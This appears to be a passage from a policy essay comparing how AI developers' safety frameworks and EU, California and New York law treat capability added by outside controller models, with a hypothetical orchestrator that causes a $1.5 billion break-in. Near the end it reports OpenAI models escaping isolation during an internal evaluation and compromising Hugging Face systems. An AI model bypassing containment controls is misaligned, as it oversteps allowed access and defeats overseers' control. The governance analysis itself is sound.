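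Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, from July, has no fixed buffer and no specific rule on scaffolds. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models. A report can take new kinds of controller into account, but the policy doesn't specifically require new tests of an old model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now commits mainly to explaining publicly why it considers the remaining risk justified.

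The policy's thresholds can count capability added by a controller. One threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on what a well-resourced team could accomplish using the model, and Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars. That would pay for hundreds of controller training runs, so tests without a trained controller could understate what the team could do. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's admission that some past evaluations left out much simpler methods, such as picking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step.

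OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment. Its highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical, refers to a "tool-augmented model", so the rating covers at least some of what is added to the weights. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach this threshold, because "with the right tools and access" it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

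OpenAI's framework also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A lower bound doesn't show how much more the model can do. OpenAI measures the most dangerous abilities at each deployment the framework covers, but a customer's new controller is not an OpenAI deployment. The framework's wording may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was in progress.

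The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses outside additions most directly of the three. Its testers try to give the model scaffolding and other additions so that the results reflect the systems people will probably build with it. They also set alert thresholds below the dangerous level, and may test more often if progress might close that gap.

| Framework | Scaffolds and tools | Margin below the dangerous level | Testing after release |
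|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No specific rule, but some thresholds depend on what people could do with the model | No fixed size | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Tests aim at full capabilities, and a Critical threshold includes tools | One round of elicitation counts as a lower bound | At each covered deployment, with occasional deeper tests |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Testers add scaffolding that resembles likely use | Alert thresholds below the dangerous level | Repeated tests, more often if progress is fast |

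None of the three specifically requires testers to train a controller with the model they are testing. A provider's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes close. It includes fine-tuning, multi-agent set-ups and prompt optimisation among the methods testers should use, and says their effort should reflect the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers gave it 75 percent on this point, partly because it doesn't specify those resources.

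### The EU's line between models and systems

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems, the products built with them. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) classify models largely by the computation used to train them. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the Commission presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties to evaluate it and report serious incidents.

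A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. The law firm Freshfields explains that this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify models will become providers only in exceptional cases, and their duties will be limited to the modification.

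A controller leaves the closed model's weights untouched, so training one probably isn't a modification of that model. Even if it were, the computation involved would fall far below the guidelines' threshold. The amount of computation used to train a closed model is usually secret, and when a modifier can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. Eight H100 GPUs, each running at its theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take 13 years to reach that threshold, whereas training a controller takes perhaps a day.

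The rule is meant to find significant changes in capability. The guidelines' threshold works for retraining, but it can't detect a significant change that a controller can produce with almost no computation.

The controller is also a model. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) notes that developers use roughly 10²³ operations to train a model with one billion weights. An open-weight model with 8 billion weights is therefore probably general-purpose, but its original developer is the provider. A firm that fine-tunes it becomes a provider only if it crosses the one-third threshold. Even at the lowest fallback value, a third of 10²³ operations, reaching the threshold would take the same eight GPUs 48 days.

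The combined product falls under the rules for systems. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the company that made the model keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds it into a product takes on the duties for the system. The system duties depend on the product's purpose, and are extensive for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, but much lighter for an ordinary coding assistant.

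### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their definitions. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended New York law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws apply to anyone who trains a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and "other material modifications". Adding a small controller to such a model through an API doesn't make a firm a frontier developer, because the term covers only those who have used, or intend to use, that much computing power to train the model.

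Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that their model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A customer's controller doesn't trigger a new summary, because the developer hasn't deployed anything new.

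The laws do count outside additions in another way. Their definition of deployment includes making a model available for "combination with other software", and they exclude harm from such a combination only if the frontier model "did not materially contribute" to it. On a natural reading, a developer therefore has to consider what its model could do inside a foreseeable controller, even one it didn't build.

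Before SB 53, California considered a broader approach in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version of that bill defined a "post-training modification" to include combining a model with other software, according to the California State Assembly. SB 53 has no such term. SB 1047 also covered derivatives and later misuse, while SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for what others do downstream, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

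### One firm and three closed models

Suppose a firm fine-tunes an open-weight Qwen model with 8 billion parameters into an orchestrator and sells it in all three places. The product does general office work by calling closed models, each trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, from three large American companies. In February 2027, a customer leaves the product running unattended, and it breaks into another company's network and causes $1.5 billion in damage.

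| Law | Who assesses and documents the risk | Who has to report the incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The three companies for their models, and the firm for the system if its use brings such duties | The three companies if their models were involved, and the firm if the system is high-risk |
| California SB 53 | The three companies | The three companies, within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident |
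| New York RAISE Act | The three companies | The three companies, within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that such an incident has occurred |

In California and New York, the firm may report the incident as a member of the public but doesn't have to, even though it is the only company with a record of the whole task. Each model developer has only its own part of the conversation and may not connect it with the break-in. A developer's reporting deadline starts only when it discovers the incident or, in New York, learns enough to suspect one. If the firm says nothing, all three developers could comply with the law without ever filing a report.

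The wording also leaves doubt about which developers are responsible. If one model made the plan, another wrote the code and a third checked it, each arguably made a material contribution, but it's less clear that any one of them carried out a cyberattack, as the definition requires. Supervision by the orchestrator wouldn't take the incident outside the definition, because only "meaningful human oversight" counts. Both laws do exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, so a developer could argue that the exclusion applies if every individual answer was public knowledge and only the combination was dangerous.

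In New York, a large developer may also argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm, so it could blame the firm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a text that accompanied the governor's signature in December 2025. That text would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when "an unaffiliated third party" has modified its model. The reporting section of the amended act doesn't contain that sentence. Even if it did, adding an orchestrator might not count as modifying a model.

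In the EU, the main doubt is how to classify the product. If the firm sells it as a single model through an API, as Sakana AI does elsewhere with Fugu, customers have little reason to think of it as a system. A regulator could ask whether it is a new general-purpose model, but the computation thresholds provide no good way to count the contribution of three models the firm didn't train. If one of the three companies has explicitly excluded the EU market, it no longer carries the model duties there, and they may pass to the firm.

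### Who should carry the duties?

The case for regulating the combined system is that its seller knows things the model developers don't. The seller chooses the models, writes or trains the instructions, and can test the finished product. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) urges governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. OpenAI would benefit from sharing the burden, but the worked case supports its argument, because a reporting duty that excluded the seller would miss the best evidence.

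The case for keeping duties on frontier developers is mostly practical. There are only a few of them, they have large budgets, and their training runs are hard to hide. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can train a controller in private, and most controllers will do ordinary tasks such as filling in tax returns. SB 53's findings include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. People who train controllers to commit crimes won't register them, so rules for controllers would mainly affect honest firms. Serious incidents can also begin inside a frontier developer. The same OpenAI document describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, in which OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

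The low cost of controllers is also a reason to expect more from developers' own tests. A large training run with a frontier model costs about $10,500 in API calls by the earlier estimate, so a developer could train ten controllers, each for a different dangerous ability, for roughly $100,000. This would give a much better estimate of the elicitation gap than a standard scaffold does, though it wouldn't cover methods invented later.

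The law could fill the gap in reporting by requiring firms that sell orchestrators to the public to keep records and report serious incidents to the model developers and the authorities, without requiring a full risk assessment from every small company. These firms are much easier to find than people who train orchestrators at home. The rule would have to depend on the number of customers or the product's use, because a computation threshold low enough to cover controllers would also cover thousands of harmless projects.

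California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. These reviews give the state a regular chance to consider capability added from outside. The department's instructions are to keep the definitions focused on models and developers at the frontier, and to prefer criteria that outsiders can verify. Both instructions favour leaving small controllers out. But the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that new legislation may then be needed.
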